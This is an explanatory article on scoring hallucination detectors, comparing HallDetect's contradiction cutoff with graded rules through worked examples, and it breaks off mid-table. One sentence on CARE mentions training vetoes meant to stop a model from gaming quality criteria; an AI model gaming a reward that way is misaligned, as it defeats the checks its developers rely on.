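# Contradiction Cutoffs and Graded Scores in Hallucination Detection

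## How a response becomes a hallucination score

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, write fluent text whether or not it has any basis. Users often give the model a source to work from, such as an article to summarise or a company's documents for answering a customer's question. In that setting, hallucination means content in the response that the source contradicts or does not support. A hallucination detector is a second program that compares the response with the source and returns a hallucination score, a yes-or-no flag, or both.

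A response usually makes many statements, and some can be right while others are wrong. The designer of a detector therefore has to choose how to combine the judgements of individual statements into one score. Under a contradiction cutoff, a single failed statement gives the whole response the maximum score. A graded score rises with how many statements fail, or how badly they fail.

### From text to number in four steps

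Suppose a museum's website has a chatbot that uses the visitor page as its source. The page lists four facts: the museum opens at 10 a.m., adult tickets cost £8, children under five enter free, and the café is on the ground floor. When a visitor asks for basic information, the chatbot replies that the museum opens at 10 a.m., adults pay £8, children under twelve enter free, and there is a café on the ground floor.

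The detector first splits the response into claims, single statements that a checker can test on their own. This response has four. Each claim has to make sense alone, because a checker cannot test "it opens at 10 a.m." without knowing what "it" refers to. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had a language model replace pronouns with names and restore missing times and causes before anyone checked a claim. They used eleven models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, and each answer yielded 11.3 claims on average. Splitting helps because a checker can miss an error in a longer sentence. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), when a scientific sentence bundles three facts, strong evidence for two of them can outweigh a contradiction of the third. Splitting seems to go wrong rarely, though the evidence comes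 from a small sample. A hand check of 410 claims from 15 responses in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found one claim that misstated its response and three that the splitter had left out.

Next, the detector looks for evidence. Sources can run to many pages, so designers commonly cut them into passages and compare each claim with each passage. This can separate sentences that a claim depends on. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a free-trial policy in which one sentence limits the trial to new users with a verified identity, and a later one lets eligible users ask for seven extra days. The claim that verified new users can extend the trial by a week needs both sentences. No short passage contained both, so the first search found no support, and only a second search over the whole policy corrected the error.

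The third step gives each claim a number, the claim score. One common tool for this is an entailment model, a classifier that takes a text and a claim and returns the probabilities that the text supports the claim, contradicts it, or is neutral toward it. For the claim about children under twelve, a good entailment model would put nearly all the probability on contradiction. The other common tool is a language-model judge, a general-purpose model prompted to choose a verdict based on the evidence.

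The share of claims marked unsupported depends heavily on the checking tool. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) audited a Reddit feature that writes answers from users' comments. MiniCheck, a compact trained checker, found no support for 28.8% of 2,000 claims, while a language-model judge found none for 11.0%. The two agreed that a claim was unsupported in only 8.7% of cases. A tool's "unsupported" labels can also be less reliable than its "supported" ones. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), human annotators checked one automatic method's labels against web evidence. On the claims where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. If a scoring rule fails a response for one "unsupported" label, a single wrong label can fail an accurate response.

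In the last step, aggregation, the detector combines the claim scores into one score or verdict for the whole response. HallDetect, the detector presented in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026), follows this order and ends with a contradiction cutoff.

### Contradicted, unsupported, untrue

The claim about children under twelve is contradicted, since the visitor page sets the limit at five. If the chatbot had instead written that the museum has a car park, that claim would be unsupported, because the page does not mention parking and so neither confirms nor denies it.

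Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew an early version of this distinction in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They used "intrinsic" for hallucinations that garble material from the document and "extrinsic" for those that bring in material from outside it. Later writers mostly use "intrinsic" for claims that contradict the source and "extrinsic" for claims the source cannot confirm, as Alansari and Luqman (2025) do in *Large Language Models Hallucination*. Both kinds appear in the machine-written memos in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026). One memo stated that a company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, though its filing did. Another claim put the average customer purchase at $89.11, a figure with no counterpart in the source documents.

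Judges easily confuse unsupported claims with refuted ones. *LLMpedia* (2026) gives its judge a hard rule, with worked examples, that a claim never counts as refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it. Without this rule, a naive judge overcounts false claims. Unsupported claims are also common. Niwa and colleagues had annotators check 1,913 claims against web pages from vetted sites. The evidence supported 48.6% of the claims, refuted 13.1%, and was inconclusive for 29.2%. The rest were opinions and other uncheckable statements. Counting unsupported claims as well as contradictions therefore raises the share of claims marked as faulty from 13.1% to 42.3%.

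Researchers call agreement with the source faithfulness and agreement with the world factuality, and a response can have one without the other. The museum may have a car park, in which case the claim is true but still unsupported. The page may also be out of date and tickets may now cost £9, in which case the chatbot repeated its source correctly but misinformed the visitor. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A specialist in summarisation might call that reply a hallucination, while a specialist in open-ended question answering might not.

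Detectors that work from a source usually judge a response by its faithfulness to that source. *HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark of model errors, counts an unfaithful statement in a summary as hallucinated even if it is correct. An example from Yu and colleagues shows why this standard is practical. When a customer asks whether a subscription includes priority support, the answer should come from the current documents, not the model's memory, because the terms differ between plans and change over time.

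The objection to counting only the source as evidence is that it penalizes useful background knowledge. This objection was weak in 2020, when Maynez and colleagues found that more than 90% of the extrinsic additions in their summaries were wrong. It became stronger when Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of the added content was true. People also add such content on purpose. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those of five recent models. On a set of science-news summaries that were meant to explain technical terms, the human summaries scored below the models' average when only the source counted as evidence, but their scores recovered when checkers accepted outside knowledge.

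In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) show how much the two standards can differ. They had GPT-5.4 judge 300 answers by a smaller model against short reference answers, then compared its marks with a human annotator's labels for factual errors. When instructed to check faithfulness, the judge wrongly marked 110 answers as hallucinated and missed one that contained an error. When instructed to distinguish claims missing from the reference from claims that contradict it, the judge wrongly marked 20 and missed 13. Many of the 110 marks would have been correct under a faithfulness standard, and references only a few words long widen the gap more than full documents would.

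### One false claim in four

In the museum example, three of the chatbot's four claims agree with the page and one contradicts it. Averaging over the claims makes the response 75% sound, which is a hallucination score of 0.25. If any error counts, the whole response is classified as hallucinated.

It is not obvious which description is better. A parent with a ten-year-old will arrive expecting a free ticket, and the three correct claims won't help. But the strict rule gives this response the same verdict as one that also gets the hours, the price and the café wrong.

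Researchers have disagreed about what counts as a hallucination for about as long as they have checked responses claim by claim. Maynez and colleagues (2020), who worked with one-sentence summaries, counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support. *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) showed why summaries should be checked in small pieces. An entailment model that read a whole document and a three-sentence summary gave a probability of 0.91 that the document supported the summary, although the third sentence had no basis in it. When the same model compared the texts sentence by sentence, the unsupported sentence was easy to identify. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) aimed to detect false statements about the world and used no source text. It drew extra answers from the same model and tested each sentence of the original answer against them, on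 the theory that facts the model has learned recur across answers while invented details vary.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) argued for averaging in *FActScore*. They broke model-written biographies into short facts and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. In their illustration, two biographies score 66.7% and 10.0%, while the strict rule of some earlier work would give both zero. A weakness of their average is that it weights every fact equally. In the collection of Niwa and colleagues, one response to a question about whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free wrongly states that it normally costs money. Only a quarter of the claims in that collection answer the question directly, so a response can get the answer wrong and still have a high average.

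Strict rules also differ in what they count as an error. Yu and colleagues flag a response if any claim is contradicted or unsupported. Under the unified definition of Liu and colleagues, a response counts as a hallucination only if at least one claim is false, and claims of unknown status do not count. If the museum's chatbot made a claim about the car park that could be neither confirmed nor refuted, instead of the claim about free tickets for under-twelves, the first rule would flag the response and the second would not.

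### Counting a detector's mistakes

The designer sets a threshold, and the detector flags any response that scores at or above it. Averaging gives the museum response a score of 0.25, so it passes with a threshold of 0.5, but the detector flags it with a threshold of 0.2. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, some correct and some not.

Suppose people have read 100 responses and found 40 of them hallucinated, and a detector then gives its own verdicts:

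| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Faithful | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The 18 faithful responses with a flag are false alarms, and the 4 hallucinated responses without one are misses. Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are hallucinated, 36 out of 54, or 0.67. Recall is the share of hallucinated responses that the detector flags, 36 out of 40, or 0.90. F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

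F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.77

The same measures, applied to single claims, show how well step three works. They are unrelated to what Min and colleagues call "factual precision", the share of supported facts in a text.

The base rate is the share of responses in the collection that are hallucinated, here 40%. Precision and F1 depend heavily on it. Suppose the same detector is run on 100 responses of which only 10 are hallucinated, and it still flags 90% of the hallucinated responses and 30% of the faithful ones. It then flags 9 hallucinated responses and 27 faithful ones, so precision falls to 0.25 and F1 to 0.39.

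Real test collections differ by more than that. In the six that Laban and colleagues brought together, the share of summaries with errors ranges from 9.4% to 93.4%. A program that flagged every summary would reach an F1 of 0.17 on the collection with the lowest share and 0.97 on the one with the highest.

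## The contradiction cutoff step by step, and whether it jumps

HallDetect gives a response the maximum score of 1 if any claim fails, and a graded score below 1 otherwise. Under their formula, a claim can fail with very little evidence against it, although Oukelmoun and colleagues describe a failed claim as "confidently contradicted". The score also reaches 1 without a jump, although they describe the penalty at the cutoff as discontinuous. In a long response, the score rises so steeply near the cutoff that the effect is much the same as a jump.

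### How HallDetect scores a response

A language model first copies up to ten claims from the response. Its instructions are to copy each claim as written, however implausible, because rewording might correct errors that the later steps should catch.

HallDetect then divides the source into windows, which are runs of consecutive sentences. One window holds the whole source, two hold half each, and sets of up to four, eight and sixteen hold progressively shorter pieces, for at most 31 windows. Short windows make it easier to find a contradiction in a single sentence, and long ones help with claims that draw on several sentences.

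An entailment model compares every claim with every window. HallDetect keeps the highest support probability from any window and, separately, the highest contradiction probability from any window. The claim score S is the difference:

S = highest support − highest contradiction

S runs from −1 to 1. The two probabilities often come from different windows, so they can add up to more than 1. If one sentence supports a claim with probability 0.9 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9, S is 0.

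To combine n claim scores, HallDetect takes their geometric mean, which is the nth root of their product, and subtracts it from 1:

response score = 1 − (S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ)^(1/n)

If any S is 0 or less, HallDetect sets the response score to 1 instead of using this formula. It flags every response that scores 0.5 or more.

A geometric mean needs a special rule for negative numbers. Two negative scores have a positive product, so a second error could partly cancel the first. A single negative score makes the product negative, and if the number of claims is even, the mean would be an even root of a negative number, which has no real value.

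### The transit plan

Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate the rule with an eight-sentence news report about a city council approving a transit plan. The mayor, Lena Ortiz, says the expansion will shorten commutes, and council member David Hsu votes against it. The response to be checked makes three claims. The probabilities are illustrative and do not come from an actual run.

| Claim | Highest support | Highest contradiction | S |
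|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved a $4.2 million plan to extend the light-rail line | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Mayor Ortiz opposed the expansion | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
| The new stations will have underground parking | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

Two scores are negative, so the response score is 1. Without the special rule, the two minus signs would cancel and the formula would give 0.55, barely enough to flag the response.

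The claim about the mayor fits the phrase "confidently contradicted", but the claim about parking does not, because the report never mentions parking. Its contradiction probability of 0.21 comes from a sentence saying that the plan leaves existing bus routes unchanged. Yet if the response had contained only the claims about the council and the parking, its score would still have been 1. The rule applies whenever contradiction is at least as high as support, however low both are. A claim with 0.02 for support and 0.03 for contradiction would also trigger the maximum, even if the entailment model assigned neutral a probability near 1 in every window.

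Flagging the parking claim can be defended because an unsupported claim is also a hallucination. Oukelmoun and colleagues write that in an audit a single unsupported statement may invalidate the whole output. But the sign of S is a poor test for missing support. If the sentence about bus routes had produced a contradiction probability of 0.05 instead of 0.21, S would have been +0.01. The source would have supported the claim no better, yet HallDetect would not have flagged it in a response with nine well-supported claims.

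Other strict detectors avoid this by using labels. RT4CHART, Yu and colleagues' detector, labels a response contradicted if any claim is contradicted. If no claim is contradicted but at least one lacks evidence, the response gets a separate label for missing evidence. *RefChecker* (2024) ranks the labels in the same way and gives the response the worst label among its claims. Under either rule, a response whose only fault was the parking claim would fail, and the reader would know from the label that the source didn't address that claim. With HallDetect's score of 1, the reader has to work that out from the individual claims and the windows behind them.

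### Why unsupported claims lie close to the cutoff

A good entailment model gives an unsupported claim a high neutral probability, so the probabilities of support and contradiction are both small. S is the difference between them, so it is near 0, where HallDetect places its cutoff.

In *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023) studied the same subtraction with an entailment model trained on the same five datasets as HallDetect's. They applied it to nine collections of summaries, dialogue replies and paraphrases. About 2,700 faithful texts had a support probability near 0. The model classed almost all of these as neutral, so their S was also near 0. Nearly all the texts it classed as contradictory were unfaithful. A strongly negative S is therefore good evidence of a hallucination, and an S just below 0 is weak evidence.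 Steen and colleagues compared each whole text with its source, so their results may not apply exactly to single claims and many windows.

One of their examples shows how a faithful text can be neutral. In a dialogue, a speaker replies that they love American pancakes, which are like Scotch pancakes. The source confirms only the resemblance, but the annotators labelled the reply faithful because nobody expects a source for a personal remark. HallDetect's first step could easily turn that remark into a separate claim. If that claim's S were −0.01, the whole reply would get the maximum score.

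Neutral claims can also be far more common than contradicted ones. In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), a legal expert labelled 838 claims from AI answers about the EU's data protection regulation and Luxembourg's civil code. The legal text supported 579, was neutral towards 228 and contradicted 31. In a collection like that, neutral claims outnumber contradicted ones by about seven to one, and small errors by the entailment model can put any neutral claim on either side of zero.

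Taking the highest probability over many windows makes such errors more likely. Suppose the museum page from the earlier example also described a temporary exhibition and added, in a separate sentence, "It opens at 11 a.m." An entailment model that saw only this sentence could take "it" to mean the museum, and so find a contradiction with the claim that the museum opens at 10 a.m. Longer windows would make clear that "it" means the exhibition, but HallDetect keeps only the highest contradiction probability, so the claim could lose most of its score even if another window fully supported it. Oukelmoun and colleagues say the main bottleneck in their pipeline is pronouns separated from the words they refer to, because these produce spurious contradictions.

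If each of 31 windows had a 1% chance of producing a spuriously high contradiction probability, and the errors were independent, about 27% of claims would have at least one such window. The true figure would be lower because the windows overlap and tend to share their errors. Similarly, one window with a spuriously high support probability can make an unsupported claim look supported. The sign of S for a neutral claim may therefore depend on which misleading window has the more extreme probability.

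Laban and colleagues had this problem with support probabilities. Their simpler detector used only the highest support probability for each summary sentence, and they found this "highly sensitive to extrema". A second version used a small trained layer to combine the full distribution of support probabilities. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of consistent summaries classified correctly and the share of inconsistent summaries classified correctly. Its average across six collections rose from 72.1% with the simpler detector to 74.4% with the second version. On one collection it fell from 70.4% to 64.7%, and some of the average gain may come from the extra training.

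Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, also picked the strongest support and the strongest contradiction independently, but they counted a claim as neutral unless one of the two probabilities was above 0.5. Under that rule, with the transit-plan numbers, the parking claim would be neutral and the claim about the mayor would be contradicted. They also warn that an entailment model's scores are not calibrated, especially on unfamiliar kinds of text. A contradiction score of 0.21 does not mean a 21% chance of contradiction, so we can learn little from its being higher than 0.06.

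A further safeguard is to run the model again on the strongest supporting and contradicting sentences together. In a test on a collection of contracts, this raised F1 for contradictions from 0.26 to 0.40. HallDetect uses neither the margin nor this second run.

### Does the score jump at zero?

According to Oukelmoun and colleagues, the cutoff "makes the penalty discontinuous" at the point where contradiction overtakes support. A score is discontinuous at a point if it changes by a fixed amount there, however small the change in the input. To check whether this happens, keep all the claim scores but one fixed at positive values, and call their product A. The response score is then

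1 − (A × S)^(1/n)

where S is the score of the remaining claim. As S falls towards 0, A × S falls towards 0, and so does its nth root. The response score therefore rises towards 1, which is exactly the value that the cutoff assigns when S reaches 0. The two parts of the rule meet, and there is no jump. The cutoff has the same effect as replacing every negative S with 0 and then using the ordinary formula, which is continuous everywhere.

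The slope does change abruptly at zero. Below zero the response score stays at 1, so the slope is 0. Above zero, calculus gives the rate at which the response score falls as S rises:

slope = G / (n × S)

G is the geometric mean of all the claim scores. With a single claim, G equals S and the slope is always 1. With two or more claims, S shrinks faster than G as S approaches 0, so the slope grows without limit.

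Ten claims, nine of them with an S of 0.95, show how steep this gets:

| S of the tenth claim | Response score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | pass |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | pass |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | pass |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | pass |
| 0.001 | 0.52 | flag |
| 0.000001 | 0.76 | flag |
| 0 or less | 1.00 | flag |

The score rises from 0.40 to 1.00 as S falls from 0.01 to 0. For the response to score 0.99, S would have to be about 0.00000000000000000002, which is far smaller than any meaningful difference in an entailment model's probabilities. A user who compares a claim at +0.01 with one at −0.01 will see the score go from 0.40 to 1.00 and may reasonably call that a jump. Oukelmoun and colleagues therefore describe what a user would see, although they are wrong about the mathematics.

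The steepness comes from the geometric mean, which designers often choose because it penalizes uneven scores. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video, illustrates this. The scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 have the same ordinary average as 1, 0.75 and 0.05, but the geometric means are 0.600 and 0.335. *VAHBench* also puts a small floor under each score, which limits extreme penalties near zero but makes all scores below the floor count the same. HallDetect has no floor above zero, so it doesn't limit how far a tiny positive S can lower the geometric mean.

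This sensitivity can hurt detection. The detector in *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) scores each pair of neighbouring words by a language model's confidence in them and uses the lowest score as its signal. If the confidence in one word is near zero, an ordinary average of the pair is still about half the other word's confidence, while the geometric mean is near zero. Switching to the geometric mean cut AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a hallucinated item as more suspect than a faithful one, by about 20 points on RAGTruth, a collection of responses based on sources. In HallDetect, too, a noisy value near zero would outweigh the sound value beside it, but the 20-point loss is a poor guide to the size of the effect there because word confidence is a different signal from entailment.

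### Longer responses have a lower pass mark

How weak can a single claim be before HallDetect flags the response? Suppose the other n − 1 claims each have an S of 0.95. The response passes if its geometric mean is above 0.5:

(0.95^(n−1) × S)^(1/n) > 0.5

Raising both sides to the nth power and dividing by 0.95^(n−1) gives the pass mark for the weak claim:

S > 0.5^n / 0.95^(n−1)

Each additional sound claim multiplies the pass mark by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, so it nearly halves every time.

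| Claims in the response | S that the weak claim must exceed | Response score if its S is +0.01 | Response score if its S is −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.0015 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

In a response with one claim, the cutoff doesn't change the verdict, because the graded part already flags every score up to 0.5. With five claims, a score of +0.01 still leads to a flag. With eight or more, it leads to a pass, and the verdict on a weak claim depends almost entirely on the sign of S. HallDetect extracts at most ten claims, so the graded part gets no more lenient than in the last row unless the other claims score above 0.95.

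The graded part depends on the share of weak claims and gets stricter again as that share rises, so two equally weak claims out of ten have the same pass mark as one out of five.

Some leniency of this kind is reasonable in a graded score, because one doubtful statement in ten is a smaller fault than a response consisting of a single doubtful statement. An ordinary average is lenient in the same way. This leniency is harder to justify alongside a fixed cutoff. In a ten-claim response, HallDetect lets an unsupported claim through at +0.01 because the other nine are sound, but ignores those nine if the claim scores −0.01.

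A strict score can apply the same standard to responses of any length. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, includes a version of SelfCheckGPT that averages each sentence's contradiction probability over the extra answers, then uses the highest sentence average as the response score. One bad sentence is enough to raise the score, in proportion to how bad it is. A threshold of 0.5 on the response is therefore also a threshold of 0.5 on its worst sentence, however many sentences it has. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a similar rule for AI agents, in which the overall score is a weighted average of several checks, capped at the lowest score on any critical check. If every claim in a response counted as a critical check, the response score would be the score of its weakest claim.

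### An average with a veto does jump

For comparison, *HalluScan* (2026) includes a detector that takes an ordinary average of the claims' support probabilities and subtracts it from 1. A variant could use HallDetect's S in place of the support probability and add a veto that sets the response score to 1 whenever any S is 0 or less.

With nine claims at 0.95 and the tenth just above 0, the average is 8.55/10 = 0.855, and the response score is 0.145. When the tenth claim reaches 0, the response score jumps to 1. The score is discontinuous there because the gap remains however close the tenth claim gets to 0 from above. The jump also grows with the number of claims, from 0.63 with three to 0.76 with five and 0.855 with ten.

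Designers use vetoes of this kind when they train models. *CARE* (2026) rewards a language model for meeting a list of quality criteria, then multiplies the reward by zero if the response breaks any hard constraint. The constraints are meant to stop the model from gaming the criteria. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, gives weighted partial credit for each criterion but cancels the credit if a checker confirms a specified error. Both vetoes depend on a yes-or-no check, so a response can't break a constraint only slightly. A veto on S needs more care because S can take any value near zero.

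The step in a yes-or-no verdict has a different cause, the threshold, which creates a step even when the underlying score changes smoothly. If a response has one claim and its S drops from 0.501 to 0.499, the HallDetect score rises only from 0.499 to 0.501, but the verdict changes from pass to flag. Applying a threshold to an ordinary average with no veto would also create a step.

In the ten-claim example, the average with a veto jumps from 0.145 to 1, so the verdict changes at S = 0 for any threshold between those values. But HallDetect's score is continuous, so a designer can move the point where the verdict changes by choosing another threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the pass mark in the ten-claim example from 0.0015 to 0.17. Most neutral claims would then fall well below the pass mark, so small errors would no longer decide their verdicts. The verdicts would be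 more consistent, but there would be more flags, including on harmless remarks like the one about pancakes.

How much harm a jump does depends on where it is. A veto that required a contradiction probability above 0.5 would still be discontinuous, but the parking claim, at 0.21, would be well below the cutoff, and the results of Steen and colleagues suggest that few faithful texts would come near it. HallDetect's score is continuous but steepest where neutral claims cluster, which may well make its verdicts more erratic than a jump in a better place would.

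### Repeat runs, rewording and new verifiers

HallDetect's entailment model always gives the same probabilities for the same claim and window, but the model that extracts the claims can word or divide them differently on a second run unless the random seed is fixed. This is because Oukelmoun and colleagues set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to 0.2. They report single runs with no measure of variation, so it isn't known how often HallDetect's verdicts change between runs.

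Suppose a response has two sound claims at 0.95 and one weak claim at 0.05. It scores 0.64, and HallDetect flags it. If the next run splits each sound claim into two, and all four parts also score 0.95, the response scores 0.47 and passes, even though its text, the source and the weak claim's score are unchanged. Splitting can also alter the claim scores. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that how finely claims are split affects accuracy differently for different verifiers, so there may be no level of detail that suits them all.

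Detectors that use a language-model judge in place of an entailment model have a second source of randomness. Earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran judges many times on identical inputs from 29 tasks. On average, a majority vote needed 11 trials to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 trials. Neither result is specific to checking claims against a source, but the effect of one unstable verdict depends on how a detector combines its verdicts. If the verdict on one of ten claims flips, an average changes by 0.1, while under a cutoff the score of an otherwise faithful response goes from 0 to 1.

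Rewording a claim can change an entailment model's verdict even when the meaning stays the same. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, took claims that entailment models had classified correctly and generated five paraphrases of each, keeping only those the model itself judged equivalent to the original. Human annotators agreed with 99% of these judgments in a sample of 100 pairs. On text like its training data, DeBERTa-large, a close relative of HallDetect's entailment model, gave at least one of the five paraphrases a different label for 11.5% of the claims. Across all six models and on less familiar text, the figure was 23.7%. More than half of the changes were to the opposite label, such as from support to contradiction.

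These rates could overstate the risk for HallDetect, because they count a claim if any of five paraphrases changes its label, and a single rewording would change fewer labels. HallDetect's entailment model was also trained on more varied data, which may make it more stable. The rates could also understate the risk, because they count only label changes. A claim can stay neutral and still cross HallDetect's cutoff, since even a shift in S from +0.01 to −0.01 is enough.

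A small change of verifier could have the same effect. Suppose an updated entailment model gives a neutral claim a contradiction probability of 0.07 where the old one gave 0.05, and both give 0.06 for support. This difference is negligible for most purposes, but in the ten-claim example it raises the response score from 0.40 to 1.00. Larger differences between verifiers are common. When Laban and colleagues changed only the training data, keeping the entailment model's size and the scoring rule fixed, balanced accuracy ranged from 66.6% to 72.1%. A threshold or cutoff that suits one verifier may therefore need to be rechecked after an update. For HallDetect, the responses to check first are long ones with a claim score close to zero.

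## What a saturated score loses and graded scores keep

HallDetect gives a response the maximum score of 1 once any of its claims scores 0 or less. A ten-claim summary with one harmless remark scored at −0.01 therefore gets the same score as a summary that contradicts its source ten times. The score is then saturated, meaning that further errors don't change it. Corrections may not change it either, because a summary with nine of its ten contradictions repaired still scores 1.

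Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that one contradicted claim "saturates the score" however well the source supports the others. HallDetect therefore gives graded scores only to responses in which it finds no contradiction, although a reviewer most needs to rank the responses in which it does find one.

### Sixty responses with the same score

Suppose HallDetect scores 200 responses, of which 48 are hallucinated. It gives 60 of them a score of exactly 1, and 36 of those 60 are hallucinated. A reviewer has time to read 20. Because the 60 are tied, the reviewer picks 20 of them at random and finds 12 hallucinated responses on average (20 × 36/60), usually between 9 and 15. If the scores ranked the responses perfectly, all 20 would be hallucinated.

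The claim scores behind the 60 scores of 1 could help a reviewer choose which responses to check. If 25 of the 60 responses have two or more failed claims, and 20 of those 25 are hallucinated, a reviewer who picks 20 of the 25 at random finds 16 hallucinated responses on average. The gain depends on failed claims indicating real errors. If most of them are mistakes by the entailment model, sorting responses by the number of failed claims may only move the longest ones to the top.

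A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. Raising it from 0.5 towards 1 drops the responses with intermediate scores, and precision may improve until only the 60 are left. Precision is then 0.60, and the threshold can't go any higher. A customer who wants 80% of flags to be correct can't get that from this score, even by accepting many more misses.

A precision-recall curve has the same limit. When all scores differ, lowering the threshold flags responses one at a time, starting with the most suspect. Here the highest threshold flags all 60 tied responses together, so the first point is at a recall of 0.75 (36 of 48) and a precision of 0.60, and no threshold gives a point at lower recall. A plot may still show a line there, because the Python library scikit-learn adds an endpoint with recall 0 and precision 1 that corresponds to no threshold. A straight line from that endpoint to the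 first real point shows a precision of 0.80 at a recall of 0.375, but random picks from the 60 would give about 0.60.

The ties barely affect AUROC, so a detector can have a good AUROC and still produce a poor review queue. AUROC compares every hallucinated response with every faithful one and counts a tie as half a success. The 60 saturated responses contain 36 × 24 = 864 of these pairs, out of 48 × 152 = 7,296 in total. Ranking these 60 perfectly would raise AUROC by only 0.06, but it would raise the number of hallucinations the reviewer finds from 12 to 20.

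Oukelmoun and colleagues report precision and recall only at a threshold of 0.5, and leave precision-recall curves and AUROC to future work. Their results don't show how many flagged responses score exactly 1, so the size of the tied group in practice is unknown.

Detectors that return only a flag have these ties by design. *JointCQ* (2025), which looks for false statements about the world, counts a sentence as hallucinated if any of its claims fails, and a response as hallucinated if any of its sentences is. It treats claims it can't verify as sound. Its evaluation also assigns each claim to the most similar sentence in the response if their similarity is above 0.5. It ignores failed claims that match no sentence above that threshold, so a response can pass despite them.

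### Formulas for a graded score

To compare other rules on equal terms, it helps to turn each claim score S into a claim risk between 0 and 1:

risk = (1 − S) / 2

A fully supported claim has a risk of 0, a fully contradicted one has a risk of 1, and a claim with equal support and contradiction has a risk of 0.5.

The simplest graded score is the average risk:

response score = (risk₁ + risk₂ + … + riskₙ) / n

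The entailment detector in *HalluScan* works this way, except that it ignores contradiction. A single claim can change the score by at most 1/n.

Another detector in the same benchmark uses a language model to judge whether each claim is supported, then subtracts the share of supported claims from 1. A claim that narrowly fails therefore counts as much as a flat contradiction. Many short responses also tie, since a response with three claims can get only four different scores.

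A worst-claim rule gives the response the risk of its worst claim:

response score = max(risk₁, risk₂, …, riskₙ)

In summarisation, *FIZZ* (2024) splits a summary into short facts and scores each by its highest support probability from any sentence in the document. It rechecks some facts against longer passages, then uses the lowest fact score as the summary's score. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) applies the same idea to whole sentences, then takes an equally weighted average of the result and two other signals. The worst sentence can therefore contribute at most a third of the combined score.

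The version of SelfCheckGPT in *OpenHalDet* also goes by the worst sentence, but measures it by contradiction.

Which claim ranks as worst can depend on whether a rule measures support or contradiction. In the transit-plan example, the contradicted claim about the mayor had a support probability of 0.18 and the unsupported claim about parking had 0.06, so a rule based only on support ranks the parking claim as worse. A rule based on contradiction ranks the mayor claim as far worse, at 0.86 against 0.21. Claim risk uses both probabilities and gives 0.84 for the mayor claim and about 0.58 for the parking claim. Rules based only on support also tend to score unsupported and contradicted claims close together near the maximum, which brings back some of the crowding that a graded score is meant to avoid.

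A designer can also keep HallDetect's geometric mean and replace every S below a small floor, such as 0.01, with the floor:

response score = 1 − (max(S₁, 0.01) × … × max(Sₙ, 0.01))^(1/n)

The score then stays below 1 and keeps rising as more claims fail. In a response with ten claims, each additional failure lowers the mean by about 37% of its current value if the claim would otherwise have scored 0.95.

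Power means cover the whole range between the average and the worst claim. Call 1 − risk the soundness of a claim, q. The power mean with exponent p is:

M = ((q₁^p + q₂^p + … + qₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The response score is 1 − M. With p = 1, the score is the average risk. As p falls, low soundness values count for more. M is the geometric mean in the limit at p = 0 and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and as p goes to minus infinity the score approaches the risk of the worst claim. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this family to match images with queries that set several conditions, such as "umbrella and no person". When p is 0 or less, one claim with a soundness of exactly 0 still gives the maximum score, but that requires S = −1, meaning complete certainty of a contradiction and no support anywhere.

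Two other options stay closer to a strict rule. A cutoff with a margin gives the maximum score only if some S is clearly negative, say −0.5 or lower, and uses a graded rule otherwise. A count is the number of failed claims, so only the length of the response limits it.

### Four responses, ten rules

In this example, four responses, A to D, have ten claims each. Every claim in A has an S of 0.95. B has one claim at −0.68, like the claim about the mayor. C has one at −0.01, and D has five at −0.68. The other claims in B, C and D are at 0.95.

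| Rule | A | B | C | D |
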